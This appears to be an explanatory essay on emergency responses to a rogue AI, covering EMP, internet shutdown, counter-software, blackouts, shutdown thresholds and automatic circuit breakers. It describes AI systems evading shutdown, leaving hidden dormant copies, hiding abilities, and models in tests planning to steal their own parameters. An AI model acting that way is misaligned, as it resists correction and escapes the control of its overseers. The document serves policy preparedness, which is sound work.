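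Governments elsewhere have prepared for parts of the problem. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A recall could take too long in an emergency, and it wouldn't stop copies the provider doesn't control.

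### Worldwide options and what they would do to people

If a system had already spread across many countries, disconnecting known sites would not be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three actions the United States might take alone at short notice and doubts that any would work reliably.

The most destructive way to cut the power is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Homes, hospitals and long power lines would often have less.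 The attack could therefore cripple the people fighting the AI while leaving much of the AI's hardware intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would slow the system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and satellites and private links, with no central switch to turn them all off. Disabling the largest exchanges and key cables could disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it. Vermeer thinks it might be easier to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But people need that directory much more than software does, and a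 capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

An internet shutdown would interrupt payments, emergency services and the control of industrial equipment. People would then have to find and remove the AI from millions of machines without using the internet to organise the work.

The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. One type would spread from computer to computer and use up the computing capacity the rogue system needs, while another would look for the system and delete it. The defenders could run the second type on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have only stolen capacity. Vermeer considers this relatively promising but highly speculative. Software able to defeat a capable AI might itself be hard to control.

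Vermeer thinks that if people know which sites to target, cutting the power to a data centre cluster or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. But even a regional blackout does great harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes three classes of response to a hostile AI. The most severe includes shutting down power and industrial production, and means accepting catastrophic damage to prevent existential damage. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could directly affect life support for billions of people.

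The length of the blackout would matter as much as its extent. Gruetzemacher separates containing a system from removing it, because a contained system might have left inactive copies on many devices. If people restored the power before removing those copies, the system could start running again. Hospitals can run on generators for a few days, but nobody knows how long it would take to check every computer in a region, let alone the world.

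### Whether anyone would give the order

All of this assumes that somebody decides to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response to loss of control. It adds that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Officials are likely to have weak evidence when a shutdown would work best, especially if the copies wait before acting, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

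Suppose that shutting down a group of large sites would cost $10 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of damage if control really had been lost. On those figures a shutdown is worthwhile whenever the probability of lost control is above:

$10 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1%.

Officials who acted at that threshold would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Even if the policy were correct, the first false alarm could end several careers, and people would take later warnings less seriously.

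How disruptive a shutdown would be depends on what else the machines do. Disconnecting only the AI-focused sites would spare much of the world's email and banking, but this helps less as companies build AI into important work. A hospital that uses a model for work its staff used to do can't easily return to the old way in an afternoon. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* already describes a federal shutdown order as a risk that businesses relying on hosted models should plan for.

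Companies also have reasons to hesitate. The website If Anyone Builds It points out that data centres earn money, and that when models planned in tests to steal their own parameters, the companies explained the incidents away instead of taking the models offline. The essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares the problem to OpenAI's board dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but employees and investors objected and he was back within days. Employees and investors could defend a valuable AI system in the same way, even if it never asked them to. The comparison isn't perfect, because the board never clearly explained to the public what Altman had done, and evidence of an AI attacking hospitals would be easier to explain.

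Automatic shutdowns could avoid some of this hesitation. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. These could act within seconds on the company's own servers if the monitoring worked. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise. He thinks a hostile system calls for deliberate escalation instead, because it will adapt to people's responses.

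*Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) recommends mechanical breakers at data centres and internet providers that would cut the power once a week unless a person at each site had intervened in the preceding three hours. Nobody would have to prove that control had been lost, because the machines would turn off by default. However, operators would probably keep the power on out of habit, and an AI system would have up to a week between checks. The breakers would also have to disconnect any backup generators.

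*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that faster data centre shutdowns would help only a little, because people may not notice how powerful a system has become until it is too late. That is probably right about a system that hides its abilities well. But people may catch less careful systems earlier, and the speed of a shutdown could then determine how much damage those systems do.

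Preparation would make the decision to cut the power easier as well as faster. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know people will still have food, medicine and emergency power. Food stocks and spare generators are useful in ordinary disasters too, so governments could pay for them without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.
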